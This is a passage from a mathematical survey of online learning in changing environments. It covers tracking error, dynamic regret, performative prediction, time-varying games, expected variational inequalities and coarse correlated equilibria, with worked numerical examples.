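In *Tracking Solutions of Time-Varying Variational Inequalities*, Hadiji, Sachs and Guzmán (2026) show that an adversary can force linear tracking error on any learner, just as it can force linear dynamic regret. A guarantee therefore needs either a limit on how far the equilibrium moves or a pattern in its movement.

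### Tracking error and dynamic regret

Tracking error measures distance and dynamic regret measures loss, but for strongly convex losses each bounds the other. Suppose that in every round f_x is α-strongly convex in the decision argument and β is below α. Let T(x) be the best response to x in that round. By strong convexity, the gap ρ(x) is at least (α/2)‖x − T(x)‖². Best responses are at most β/α times as far apart as the decisions behind them, so

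‖x − x*‖ ≤ ‖x − T(x)‖ + ‖T(x) − T(x*)‖ ≤ ‖x − T(x)‖ + (β/α)‖x − x*‖.

Solving for ‖x − x*‖, squaring and adding up the rounds gives

τ ≤ (2α/(α − β)²) · dynamic regret.

If the learner's decisions do not affect the loss, β is 0 and the factor is 2/α. In the running example, with target 0.2 + 0.5x, the factor is 8, and the bound is exact because the gap is always an eighth of the squared distance.

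In the other direction, the earlier split of regret into E_n and M_n bounds the gap in round n by (G + βD)Δ_n. The distances Δ_n sum to at most √(Nτ), so dynamic regret is at most (G + βD)√(Nτ). Sublinear tracking error and sublinear dynamic regret therefore imply each other. The bound becomes linear in τ if the equilibria lie in the interior of X, because the gap then shrinks with the square of the distance.

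### The contraction bound

Many update rules bring the learner closer to the current equilibrium by a fixed factor C below 1:

‖x_{n+1} − x*_n‖ ≤ C‖x_n − x*_n‖.

Greedy play does this with C = β/α, and projected gradient descent with step μ/L² does it with C = √(1 − μ²/L²). After the step, the equilibrium moves by v_n, so Δ_{n+1} ≤ CΔ_n + v_n. The right-hand side is a weighted average of Δ_n and v_n/(1 − C), with weights C and 1 − C. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

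Δ_{n+1}² ≤ CΔ_n² + v_n²/(1 − C).

Summing over the rounds and adding Δ_1² to both sides gives τ ≤ Cτ + V/(1 − C) + Δ_1², and therefore

τ ≤ V/(1 − C)² + Δ_1²/(1 − C).

If the constant 0.2 in the running example grows by 0.05 per round and the decision set is the whole real line, the equilibrium moves by 0.1 per round. Greedy play has C = 0.5, so each round its lag becomes half the old lag plus 0.1, and it settles at 0.2. The tracking error then grows by 0.04 per round, exactly the rate the bound gives. In the concert hall example with a growing audience, the self-confirming forecast rises by 0.02 per round, and a hall that uses the last observed share as its forecast lags behind it by 0.04.

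V sums the squares of the equilibrium's moves, so many small moves add little to it. If the equilibrium moves by 1/√n in round n, V grows only like ln N, while the path length grows like √N. A bound in terms of path length would therefore be much weaker. Over 10,000 rounds the equilibrium travels a total distance of 198, yet with C = 0.5 the tracking error is at most 39 plus 2Δ_1².

Hadiji and colleagues show that no better bound in terms of V and C holds for all contracting rules. They also show that contraction does not require strong monotonicity. In a game with payoff x² + 3 sin²x + a sin²x sin²y − y² − 3 sin²y, where a is between 0 and 1, the losses are not even convex, but gradient steps still contract towards the equilibrium.

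### Why the step size must not shrink

Steps of 2/n worked well in the running example when the problem was fixed and the gradients were noisy. Without noise, these steps put the learner at the average of all past equilibria. If the equilibrium moves steadily in one direction, this average trails it by half the distance it has travelled, so the lag grows without limit.

A constant step η keeps the lag finite, at 2v/η for a drift of v per round, but the scatter caused by noise also persists. The table assumes a drift of 0.001 per round and, as before, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

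| Step size | Lag | Scatter (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.231 |
| 0.06 | 0.033 | 0.049 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 2/n, after 10,000 rounds | 5 | 0.004 |

A step of about 0.06 gives the lowest total error. In general, the squared lag is of order v²/η² and the variance of the scatter is of order η, so the best η and the mean squared error per round are both of order v^(2/3). If V is of order N^p, then v² is of order N^(p−1), and the tracking error is of order N^((2+p)/3). According to Hadiji and colleagues, Duvocelle and colleagues proved this rate in 2023 for strongly monotone games with noisy feedback. Exact feedback gives N^p. With p = ½ and N = 10,000, the tracking error is about 2,150 with noisy feedback and 100 with exact feedback, ignoring constants.

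### Problems that repeat

The contraction bound is not useful when the equilibrium jumps back and forth, because V then grows linearly. But such a problem may be easy to predict. In a repeated auction for farm produce, for instance, supply follows a seasonal cycle.

Suppose the loss is ½(x − θ_n)² on [−1, 1], where θ_n alternates between 1 and −1. A greedy learner always plays the previous θ and is off by 2 every round, so its total squared tracking error is about 40,000 over 10,000 rounds. A learner given the period of 2 can keep separate decisions for odd and even rounds, so that each decision is for a fixed problem.

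Hadiji and colleagues handle an unknown period with a method that needs only an upper limit K on it:

1. For each period i from 1 to K, run a gradient learner that assumes this period. It keeps i decisions and updates them in turn.
2. Play x, the weighted average of the K learners' current proposals z_i.
3. Observe the gradient g at x. Assign learner i the loss ⟨g, z_i⟩ + (μ/2)‖z_i − x‖², and reduce its weight exponentially in its total loss so far.
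4. Let learner i update with the gradient g + μ(z_i − x).

The method evaluates the operator once per round. If the true period is k, G is the largest gradient norm and every F_n is strongly monotone with constant μ, the tracking error is at most

((G + μD)²/μ²) · (k ln(N/k) + k + 8 ln K).

In the alternating example, with K = 10, this is about 600 over 10,000 rounds. A standard method for weighting the K learners would add a term of order √(N ln K). Strong monotonicity reduces that term to 8 ln K, because the quadratic term in step 3 penalises proposals far from the decision the learner played.

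A second version keeps the total tracking error below a constant, however large N is. It requires K evaluations per round and operators that are Lipschitz with constant L and strongly monotone with constant μ. For K = 10, k = 2 and a start within 1 of every equilibrium, the constant is about 580 if L/μ is 1 and about 553,000 if L/μ is 10. A learner that never moved would have a tracking error of at most 1 per round, so when L/μ is 10 the guarantee is better than standing still only after about 553,000 rounds.

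Both versions rely on exact feedback. In a game, the players would also have to use the same set of weights, which Hadiji and colleagues consider unnatural.

Gradient descent with a constant step that ignores the period can go wrong even if the equilibrium never moves. One example is the loss ln(1 + e^(ax²/2)), where a is 0.25 in odd rounds and 4 in even rounds. The minimum is at 0 in every round, but the algorithm's behaviour depends on the step size in a surprising way.

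| Step size | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | converges to 0 |
| 2 | diverges from every start except 0 |
| 3.9 | from some starts, settles into a cycle of 8 rounds |
| 6.1 | chaotic |
| 7.6 to 8.4 | converges to 0 from nearby starts |

Near 0, the gradient is about ax/2, so a step multiplies x by 1 − ηa/2. Two rounds multiply it by (1 − η/8)(1 − 2η), which lies between −1 and 1 if η is below 1.08 or between 7.42 and 8.5. At η = 8, the step on the steep loss makes the learner's distance from 0 15 times as large, but the step on the flat loss then puts it almost exactly at 0. This cancellation fails further from 0, so a learner that starts too far away still diverges.

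Chaos here means that, for some uncountable set of starting points, any two runs repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. The evidence is partly numerical. Hadiji and colleagues found an orbit that repeats every three double rounds, which implies chaos by a 1975 theorem of Li and Yorke. The warning from Hadiji and colleagues applies to deterministic problems with fixed steps. They leave open whether anything similar happens with noise or adaptive steps.

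### When the learner and the world both cause change

Under the earlier condition for losses that change for both reasons, the gradient at any given point changes by at most β‖x_n − x_{n−1}‖ + a_n between rounds. Cheng and colleagues call a problem predictable if the losses are also α-strongly convex and A_N, the sum of the outside changes a_n over N rounds, is sublinear in N.

The decision with the lowest loss then moves by at most (β/α)‖x_n − x_{n−1}‖ + a_n/α. A greedy learner plays the best decision from the previous round, so each of its moves equals the best decision's previous move. If α exceeds β, its moves therefore shrink toward zero except for what a_n adds. Summing them bounds its dynamic regret by G(αD + A_N)/(α − β), which is of order √N if the a_n are of order 1/√n.

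With gradient feedback, Cheng and colleagues prove a weaker bound for mirror descent, of order

1 + A_N + √(N·A_N).

With N = 10,000 and A_N = 100, the last term is 1,000. They require a small β/α and a constant step size. In a problem without outside change, the steps can shrink because the equilibrium doesn't move.

For ordinary projected gradient descent, the contraction argument removes the square root. Let γ be how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the decision argument. A step of 2/(γ + α) brings the learner closer to the current best decision by the factor c = (γ − α)/(γ + α), and the learner itself moves by at most (1 + c)Δ_n, where Δ_n is now its distance from that best decision. So

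Δ_{n+1} ≤ (c + (β/α)(1 + c))Δ_n + a_{n+1}/α.

The factor in front of Δ_n is below 1 if β/α is below α/γ. The sum of the distances and the regret are then both a multiple of 1 + A_N. The more general result of Cheng and colleagues also covers other ways of measuring distance.

At α = β, they show that sublinear regret is possible if the learner sees the whole loss function and the total outside change is finite. They conjecture that gradients alone are not enough if the total is infinite, because the last iterate of mirror descent can fail in monotone problems. The last iterate of optimistic methods does not fail this way in fixed problems, so the conjecture remains open for them.

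Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study the same mixed situation for predictive models. For example, a bank's interest rates affect who defaults, but so does a recession. In round n, a share 1 − w_n of the data responds to the model θ, and the remaining share w_n comes from an outside distribution P_n. Each round then has its own performatively stable model.

The outside share, the customers who do not react to the model, weakens the feedback. Suppose that if every customer reacted, the best model on the latest data could move 1.5 times as far as the deployed model had moved. Retraining might then never settle. If half the customers do not react, the factor falls to 0.75 and retraining contracts towards the round's stable model. A constant outside share only helps, but if P_n changes, the stable model moves too.

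Lee and Zrnic measure the loss of each model on the data it creates and compare it with the loss of that round's stable model on its own data. They call the total difference stability regret. For a feedback factor γ below 1 and a loss that changes by at most L per unit of distance, retraining in every round keeps it below

(L/(1 − γ)) · (initial distance + path length of the stable models).

Stability regret differs from dynamic regret, which tests alternatives on the data that the learner's own model created. Stability regret can be negative. In the biased coin example, it would be about −42 over 10,000 rounds for a learner that always used the best model instead of the stable one, even though retraining would change that learner's model every time.

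They also bound the regret against the best model of each round, using methods that perturb the model slightly to find out how the data respond. In d dimensions, this regret is at most of order d√N times one plus the path length of the best models. With d = 10 and N = 10,000, the bound becomes uninformative once the path length reaches about 10. The proof requires a model's loss on its own data to be convex in the model. In the coin example this loss contains the term (1 − 2ε)θ², so it is not convex at ε = 0.6. If half the coins ignored the prediction, ε would in effect be 0.3 and the loss would be convex.

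### Games whose payoffs change

If the players face a different game in every round, there are several ways to measure how well they do. The table gives the main ones for zero-sum games, where the value of a game is its payoff at equilibrium.

| Measure | Benchmark | What a low total guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Individual regret | each player's best fixed strategy over all rounds | neither player would have gained much from one fixed strategy |
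| Nash equilibrium regret | the value of the sum of all the games | a total payoff near that value |
| Dynamic Nash equilibrium regret | the sum of the values of the games | a total payoff near that sum |
| Cumulative duality gap | each player's best response in each round | play near equilibrium in most rounds |
| Forgetting-factor regret | the equilibrium of each round, with recent rounds counting most | a small gap against the current equilibrium strategies |

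*No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) argues against Nash equilibrium regret, which Cardoso and colleagues proposed in 2019. This measure is the gap between the total payoff and the value of the game whose matrix is the sum of all the rounds' matrices. In the paper's example, the row player pays the column player over N rounds. The payoff matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the first half and (1, −1) and (1, −1) in the second. The value is 0 in each round of the first half and 1 in each round of the second, so players at equilibrium in every round have a total payoff of N/2. But the summed matrix has rows (N, −N) and (0, 0), and its value is 0, so these players have a regret of N/2.

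Dynamic Nash equilibrium regret moves the value inside the sum, which fixes this example but allows errors to cancel. *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the payoff ((x − 1)² + 5)(5 − y²), where x minimises and y maximises. The equilibrium is (1, 0), with value 25. At x = 2 and y = √(5/6), the payoff is 6 · 25/6 = 25, so the regret is zero even though neither player is playing their equilibrium strategy.

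Vyas and Bullins (2026), in *Online Min-Max Optimization*, show that the cumulative duality gap is at least as large as both dynamic Nash equilibrium regret and the sum of the individual regrets. This gap equals the sum of the players' dynamic regrets, as in a fixed game. The paper also constructs a case in which dynamic Nash equilibrium regret never exceeds 1 but the players' average strategies stay far from the equilibrium of the summed game. That equilibrium is useful to a player who must commit to one strategy for all rounds, but not to one who wants to follow the changes. It also gives algorithms whose average strategies approach this equilibrium.

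### How well players can follow

Zhang and colleagues give a single algorithm that bounds individual regret, dynamic Nash equilibrium regret and the duality gap. It combines many learners with different step sizes. Individual regret is of order √N in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, and the other two measures are sublinear if the games change slowly enough.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, analyse the ordinary optimistic gradient method with a constant step. They prove that the sum of the squared equilibrium gaps over all rounds is at most a constant times (1 + V + P), where V is the sum of the squared changes in the payoff matrix and P is the path length of the equilibria. If V and P both grow sublinearly in the number of rounds, the players are near equilibrium in all but a vanishing share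 of rounds.

Exact equilibria can jump even when the game hardly changes. Suppose the loss is 0.001u in odd rounds and −0.001u in even rounds, with u in [−1, 1]. The equilibrium jumps between −1 and 1, a path of length about 20,000 over 10,000 rounds. But the loss at u = 0 is always within 0.001 of the best loss. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore let the benchmark use approximate equilibria and add a constant times their errors. With u = 0 in every round, those errors total only 10. They extend the argument to variational inequalities that satisfy the Minty condition in every round.

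For strongly convex-concave games, they replace the path length with the squared path length if the players repeat each game several times before it changes. The contraction bound of Hadiji and colleagues does not require this repetition.

Optimistic gradient and extragradient behave almost identically in fixed games but can behave very differently in changing ones. Feng and colleagues showed this in 2023 for games with payoffs linear in each player's strategy and no limits on the strategies. In a simple example, the payoff is uv in odd rounds and −uv in even rounds, and the equilibrium is always the origin.

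Extragradient takes both of its gradients from the same round's game. With η = 0.1, the players are 39% closer to the origin after 100 rounds than at the start, as in the fixed game. The optimistic method uses the gradient from the previous round, which now has the wrong sign, so its correction pushes the players outwards instead of inwards. After 100 rounds they are 4.5 times as far from the origin as at the start.

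Anagnostides and colleagues described the question of whether such a difference persists under constrained strategies as open. In this example, it persists when strategies are restricted to the square [−1, 1]². Players near the origin do not touch the edges, so the optimistic method drives them away as before, while extragradient still converges. However, a player who observes only one gradient per round cannot use extragradient.

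### Rules with a long memory

Players can have low individual regret and still miss a change altogether. In *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems*, Crippa, Gur and Light (2025) simulate two sellers who can each charge 1 or 2. In the first half of the season, customers care little about price, and 2 is the better price whatever the rival does. In the second half they care more, and 1 is better. Both sellers use Exp3, a standard algorithm with low static regret. They learn to charge 2 but do not switch properly to 1 after the change.

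This happens because, against a rival who charges 2, the high price earns about 0.30 more per potential customer in the first half, while the low price earns only about 0.014 more in the second. A rule that adds up all past payoffs would need about 20 times as many rounds to reverse its preference as it took to form it. The sellers make no mistake by the standard of static regret, since 2 is the best single price for the whole season.

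Crippa and colleagues compare each player with a benchmark, the best sequence of actions that changes a limited number of times. If the number of changes in the game grows sublinearly with the number of rounds and the benchmark may change at least as often as the game, suitable algorithms, such as a standard one that restarts from time to time, follow the game's coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over joint actions that no player would leave for one fixed action. If a player's payoffs change more often than its benchmark may, the error can grow linearly.

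Averaging over a shorter window does not always help either. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (Hallak, 2026) examines a popular measure that tests the learner on the average of the last w losses. If the losses alternate between x and −x, as in the earlier example, and w is even, this average is zero everywhere, so every decision passes the test even though dynamic regret can grow linearly.

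### Weighting recent rounds

A duality gap whose sum over rounds grows sublinearly can still be large in occasional rounds, which matters to an operator who needs good play now. Liu and colleagues use a weighted sum, multiplying the gap in round n by ρ^(N−n), where N is the current round and ρ is below 1. With ρ = 0.9, a gap from 10 rounds ago has a weight of about 0.35 and one from 50 rounds ago about 0.005. The current gap has a weight of 1, so if the weighted sum tends to zero, the current gap does too.

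They prove that the total tends to zero for gradient descent-ascent with a small constant step if the payoffs are strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, the equilibria stay in the interior, and the equilibria's movement per round tends to zero. A sublinear squared path length is not enough. If the equilibrium jumps by 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, V grows only logarithmically, but the total rises again after every jump.

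The gap in this measure compares each player's strategy with the equilibrium strategy rather than the best response. For the function uv, whose equilibrium is the origin, the gap is u·0 − 0·v, which is zero for every u and v. Outside strongly convex-concave games, a forgetting-factor regret of zero therefore need not mean that the players are near equilibrium.

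## What to compute when no single equilibrium is within reach

When a problem has no equilibrium, or has one that takes exponentially long to find, the learner can instead aim for a mixture of decisions such that no single replacement would do better on average.

### A problem with no equilibrium

Let X = [−1, 1] and let the loss be f_x(x′) = s(x)·x′, where s(x) is 1 if x is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. This is the earlier adversary that picks the worse of two losses after seeing the learner's decision. There is no equilibrium because s jumps at 0. The learner's loss is |x| and the best possible loss is −1, so the gap between them is at least 1 everywhere.

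Now suppose the learner plays 0 in the first situation and −δ in the second, for some small δ > 0, and each situation occurs half the time. The learner's losses are 0 and δ, which average to δ/2. Any fixed alternative x′ has losses x′ and −x′, which average to 0. Switching to any fixed decision therefore gains δ/2.

No mixture brings the gain down to exactly zero. The average loss of a mixture is the average of |x|, and always playing 0 instead would give a loss of 0. A mixture with zero gain would therefore have to put all its weight on 0, but from there a switch to −1 gains 1.

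Online gradient descent finds this mixture on its own. Starting from 0, it alternates between −δ and 0 in steps of size δ. With δ = 0.01, its static regret over 10,000 rounds is 50, while its dynamic regret is 10,050. Low static regret is equivalent to reaching such a mixture, just as low dynamic regret is equivalent to reaching a single equilibrium.

### Expected variational inequalities

Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, turned this idea into a general problem. Given an operator F, find a probability distribution over X such that, for x drawn from it,

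E⟨F(x), x′ − x⟩ ≥ −ε for every x′ in X.

The alternative x′ must be the same for every draw. An ordinary solution of the variational inequality is the special case in which one point has all the probability. If the losses are convex, the tangent inequality implies that no fixed alternative lowers the average loss by more than ε.

A solution exists for every positive ε as long as F is bounded and measurable, and any practical F is measurable. The proof replaces F(x) with its average over a small ball around x. The averaged operator is continuous, so it has an ordinary equilibrium, and the uniform distribution over the ball around that equilibrium approximately solves the original problem. In the example above, averaging over intervals of radius δ turns the jump into a steep slope that crosses zero at 0. The uniform distribution from −δ to δ is stable up to δ/2, like the mixture of two points.

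The relaxation costs nothing if F is strongly monotone with constant μ. Setting x′ = x* and using strong monotonicity gives

μ·E‖x − x*‖² ≤ E⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≤ ε,

so the whole mixture lies close to the equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues prove something similar for quasar-convex functions, where a mixture with ε = 0 puts all its probability on minimisers. For zero-sum polymatrix games, the mean of the mixture is an equilibrium.

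In other problems, the mixture may be far from any equilibrium. With the target 0.2 + 2x, equal weights on −1 and 1 solve the relaxed problem, but their mean is 0, where the learner could still do better by moving.

A stricter version lets the alternative depend on the decision drawn, allowing every replacement φ(x) with φ from a chosen set of functions. If the set contains all functions, the average linear gap must be at most ε, so the mixture must contain an approximate equilibrium, and the problem is PPAD-hard again. In the opening example, replacing every x by −s(x) gains at least 1 for every mixture. Linear functions from X to itself are a useful middle ground, and the mixture of 0 and −δ is still stable against them up to δ.

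### Why mixtures are easier to find

The condition on the mixture is linear in its probabilities, even if F is not linear in x. A mixture of two solutions is therefore a solution, whereas ordinary equilibria can be isolated points. Linear problems of this kind come in pairs, and the partner of this one asks for a single alternative y that gains at least ε from every starting point:

⟨F(x), y − x⟩ ≤ −ε for every x in X.

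No such y exists, because at x = y the left-hand side is 0. The algorithm searches for one anyway and constructs the mixture from the failed search. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden, who used the idea to compute correlated equilibria in 2008, called it "ellipsoid against hope".

In one dimension, the search is bisection. For the opening example, it starts at the centre of [−1, 1], where F(0) = 1, so any successful y would have to be below 0. The next centre is −½, where F is −1, so y would have to be above −½. The search continues with −¼, −⅛ and so on. After 21 evaluations, the only values left lie between −2^(−20) and 0. These two endpoints rule out all the other values, and mixing them equally is stable up to about 0.0000005. In d dimensions, ellipsoids replace the intervals, and a small linear program finds the weights for the points the search has visited.

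The argument does not need monotonicity because it never compares the values of F at different points. For linear replacements, each candidate is a matrix K, and the search evaluates F at a fixed point x = Kx, where replacing x with Kx gains nothing. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total time is polynomial in d and log(1/ε).

Regret minimisation is simpler but slower for high accuracy. The learner plays x_n, observes F(x_n), and treats ⟨F(x_n), ·⟩ as its loss for the round. If its static regret after N rounds is R, it follows directly from the definition that the uniform distribution over its N decisions solves the relaxed problem with ε = R/N. Online gradient descent keeps R on the order of √N for any bounded F, so reaching an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

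To protect against linear replacements as well, the learner can apply the same idea to matrices:

1. Hold a matrix K_n that maps X into itself, and play a fixed point x_n = K_n x_n.
2. Observe F(x_n) and assign every matrix K the loss ⟨F(x_n), Kx_n⟩.
3. Take a gradient step on K_n and project the result onto the set of matrices that map X into itself.

Since K_n x_n = x_n, the matrix and the decision have the same loss, so low static regret among matrices means low regret against every linear replacement of the decision. The projection takes the most computation, because each round requires solving a quadratic program whose size grows with the square of the number of constraints on X.

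### Predictive models that change their own data

In performative prediction, where a model θ produces its own data distribution D(θ), learners may well have to settle for mixtures. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, while an optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the distribution it produces.

Perdomo and colleagues measure the response of the data with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose the data move by at most r per unit change in the model, as when loan applicants respond to a linear risk score with weights θ by changing their features from z to z − rθ. If the gradient of the loss also changes by at most κ per unit change in a data point, then β is at most rκ. Repeated retraining is greedy play, so it converges geometrically to a unique stable model if rκ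 is below α.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the convergence proof needs each of its assumptions. For example, the loss yθ′ on [−1, 1], with outcome y = rθ, is linear in θ′, so α is 0. Retraining from θ = 0.1 gives −1 and then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small r > 0 is. This failure comes from retraining fully each time. The operator F(θ) = rθ is strongly monotone, so small gradient steps converge to the stable model at 0.

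Even if the condition holds, the stable model may be bad. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Λr/α apart, where Λ is how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is useful only if the data respond weakly to the model. The biased coin from earlier shows how bad the stable model can be when they respond more strongly. Suppose μ = 0 and ε = 0.6, so the outcome is 1 with probability ½ + 0.6θX, and θ lies between −½ and ½. Then α is 2 and β is 1.2. A model that retrains from θ = 0.5 moves to 0.3, then 0.18, and on towards the stable model at 0. Its loss on its own data is 0.25 − 0.2θ², which rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the worst possible value, because retraining moves the forecasts towards one half and this makes the coin less predictable.

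If β exceeds α, finding a stable model can be PPAD-hard, even with the loss ½‖x′ − z‖². Anagnostides and colleagues prove this by turning any variational inequality into a retraining problem with target z = x − λF(x). Since x − z = λF(x), a stable point of the retraining problem solves the original inequality. For small λ, the target moves only slightly faster than x, so β/α is barely above 1, but the error tolerance is also multiplied by λ. On the cube [0, 1]^d, finding a model that is stable up to ε is hard once β/α is allowed to reach about 1 + ε/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for ε = 0.001. The problem is still tractable if β/α exceeds 1 by a small enough multiple of ε, so the boundary is sharp.

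### Mixing the models of a no-regret learner

A mixture of models is stable up to ε if no single model has an average loss more than ε below the mixture's on the data that the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that any no-regret learner produces such a mixture, no matter how the data respond to the models.

In round n the learner deploys θ_n, receives one data point z_n drawn from D(θ_n), and updates using the loss ℓ(z_n; ·). After N rounds with static regret R, the uniform mixture over θ_1, …, θ_N is stable up to R/N in expectation. The learner's algorithm must be deterministic and the losses bounded, but D can be any map, even a discontinuous one.

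The proof compares the learner with any fixed alternative θ′. Because the learner chooses θ_n before z_n is drawn, the observed difference ℓ(z_n; θ_n) − ℓ(z_n; θ′) is an unbiased estimate of the expected difference on D(θ_n). Over all rounds, the estimation errors sum to zero in expectation, and the observed differences sum to at most R. The regret bound holds against an adversary who sees θ_n before choosing the loss, so it also holds against a population that reacts to θ_n.

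An example with a jump in the data shows what the theorem adds. Suppose the model is a number θ in [0, 1] with loss (z − θ)², and the outcome z is 1 if θ is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. No single model is stable. A learner that retrains on only the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1. A learner that starts at 0 and retrains on all past outcomes plays a sequence starting 0, 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.571. The outcomes still alternate, so ½ is the best fixed model, with an average loss of ¼. The second learner's static regret over 10,000 rounds is about 3.7, so its mixture is stable up to 0.0004. But its dynamic regret is about 2,500, because at any model near ½, switching to the best model for the current outcome would reduce the loss by about ¼.

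Such jumps are common when people act on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo describe public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff receive extra help, and the actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff.

| Loss and response of the data | Single stable model | Mixture, stable after N rounds up to |
|---|---|---|
| strongly convex, β below α | exists, and gradient steps find it | (log N)/N |
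| strongly convex, β well above α | exists if the data respond continuously, but is PPAD-hard to find | (log N)/N |
| convex, any response | may not exist | 1/√N |
| squared or logistic loss, any response | may not exist | (log N)/N |

The rates in the last column hold in expectation. Farina and Perdomo's high-probability bound for a single run has an extra term of order 1/√N, and they leave open whether the faster rate can also hold with high probability. The mixture result uses one sample per round, whereas the analysis of ordinary retraining by Perdomo and colleagues needs a number of samples per round that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data to stay close to a single stable model.

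The same proof covers data that depend on every model deployed so far, a dependence that the bifunction f could not express. In that case, the guarantee is only that no fixed model would have done better on the data the learner saw. Redeploying the same models in a different order could produce different data.

It also covers several companies whose models influence the same people, such as competing navigation apps. An earlier result for this setting required the squares of the companies' ratios β/α to add up to less than 1, so it did not cover four companies with a ratio of 0.5 each. Farina and Perdomo require only that each company has low static regret on its own data. The joint history of all their models is then stable for each company, which makes it a coarse correlated equilibrium.

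### Coarse correlated equilibria

Players can approximate a coarse correlated equilibrium by each running a no-regret algorithm. Such an equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions from which no player can gain on average by switching to one fixed action. If a round is drawn uniformly at random from the past N and everyone repeats what they played in it, the most a player can gain on average by switching to a fixed action is its static regret divided by N. The distribution of past play is therefore an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium if everyone's regret is sublinear.

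Expected variational inequalities nearly match this concept, but when applied to the stacked operator of a game, they bound only the sum of the players' gains. One player might therefore gain by switching if another would lose by switching. Allowing replacements that change only one player's strategy gives the exact concept. If a player may also replace its strategy with any linear function of it, the result in games with finitely many actions is the correlated equilibrium that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, no player has a reason to deviate after learning its own recommended action.

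How quickly players reach a coarse correlated equilibrium depends on how slowly their regret grows. Against arbitrary opponents, the best possible order of regret over N rounds is √N. If all players use the same predictable rule, their payoffs change smoothly and their regret can grow more slowly. Bounds on each player's regret fell to order N^(1/4) in 2015, to log⁴N in 2021 and to log N in 2022. In August and September 2026, two papers removed the dependence on N for every game with finitely many players and actions.

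*Constant Individual Regret in General Games* bounds each player's regret by a constant of order m²¹·log⁴K in games with m players and up to K actions each. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) independently obtained a bound of order m³·log²K in *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism*. Because regret stays bounded, the history of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria at a rate of 1/N over N rounds.

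The constants in these bounds are large. With three players, 10 actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound of Abbadi and colleagues is about 87,900. The standard bound for multiplicative weights, √(2N ln K), stays below this for the first 1.7 billion rounds. The other paper's explicit bound for a game of this size is above 10⁴⁵, although its authors did not try to optimise it.

### Higher-order optimism

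Ordinary optimistic methods predict that the next payoff will equal the last one, so their error is the change between the two. Higher-order optimistic methods extrapolate the trend in past payoffs. Suppose an action's payoffs have been 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, and the next one is 0.16. Repeating the last payoff gives an error of 0.07. Extending the straight line through the last two gives 0.14, an error of 0.02. Extending the parabola through all three gives 0.16, with no error.

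Abbadi and colleagues extrapolate from m + 1 past rounds because of how changes spread through a game with m players. A player's payoffs change only if other players change their strategies. Those players change their strategies in response to their own payoffs, by an amount proportional to the small step size η. Comparing successive changes therefore traces a chain of influence back from player to player. If the chain returns to a player already visited, another part of the regret bound absorbs the effect. Otherwise it reaches a new player each time, so it must end after m players.

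High-order extrapolation without smoothing can also make predictions worse. If the payoffs alternate between 0.1 and −0.1, the parabola predicts 0.7 when the next payoff is −0.1. The error is 0.8, compared with 0.2 for ordinary optimism, and it doubles with each further order. Both papers prevent this by smoothing, which gives older rounds geometrically shrinking weight. In *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, smoothing limits the amplification of an oscillation to a factor of e, instead of 2^m.

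Bounding each player's regret separately requires a different technique. Earlier proofs bounded the sum of all players' regrets, which can be small even if one player has a regret of 1,000 and another has −1,000. Following work by Farina and colleagues in 2022, both papers let each player's algorithm choose a weight between 0 and 1 along with its strategy. A weight of 0 corresponds to zero regret, so no player's term in the proof is negative, and one player's negative regret cannot cancel another's positive regret. The weight affects how fast the strategy reacts but is not a move in the game.

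These guarantees require every player to use the rule, know m and K, and observe the exact expected payoff of each of its actions. The safeguard suggested for A2L, switching to a standard algorithm once regret exceeds the bound, also works here.

### Objections to mixtures, and replies

A coarse correlated equilibrium can include actions that no sensible player would choose. Suppose two friends each go to the café or the library, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if not. The first friend can also take a longer route to the café, which reduces that friend's payoff by 0.1. The longer route is strictly dominated, because the direct route always gives 0.1 more. Now suppose that half the time both go to the café, with the first friend taking the longer route, and half the time both go to the library. The first friend gets 0.95 on average. Always going to the café or always going to the library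 would give only 0.5, because the second friend would be there half the time. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, although the first friend takes a dominated action in half of all rounds.

Defenders of the relaxation can reply that common algorithms do not behave like this. Multiplicative weights reduces the probability of the longer route relative to the direct one by a factor of e^(−0.1η) per round, so with η = 0.1 the ratio after 1,000 rounds is about 0.00005. A correlated equilibrium also excludes the arrangement, because a player told to take the longer route would gain 0.1 by taking the direct one. Considering only linear replacements is enough to exclude it, and the computation remains polynomial, though each round takes more computation. The objection therefore holds only if all we know about the players is that they have low static regret.

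A harder limitation to get around is that no single model can replace a mixture. In the threshold example, the average of the learner's models is just above ½ and is as unstable as any other single model. A school that uses the mixture has to draw a model at random for each student, so two students with identical records may receive different predictions. Farina and Perdomo argue that this is workable because each student reacts to the prediction actually made, and the school has no reason to retrain if no single model would have done better across all students. They also report a companion method that finds stable mixtures with few deployments.

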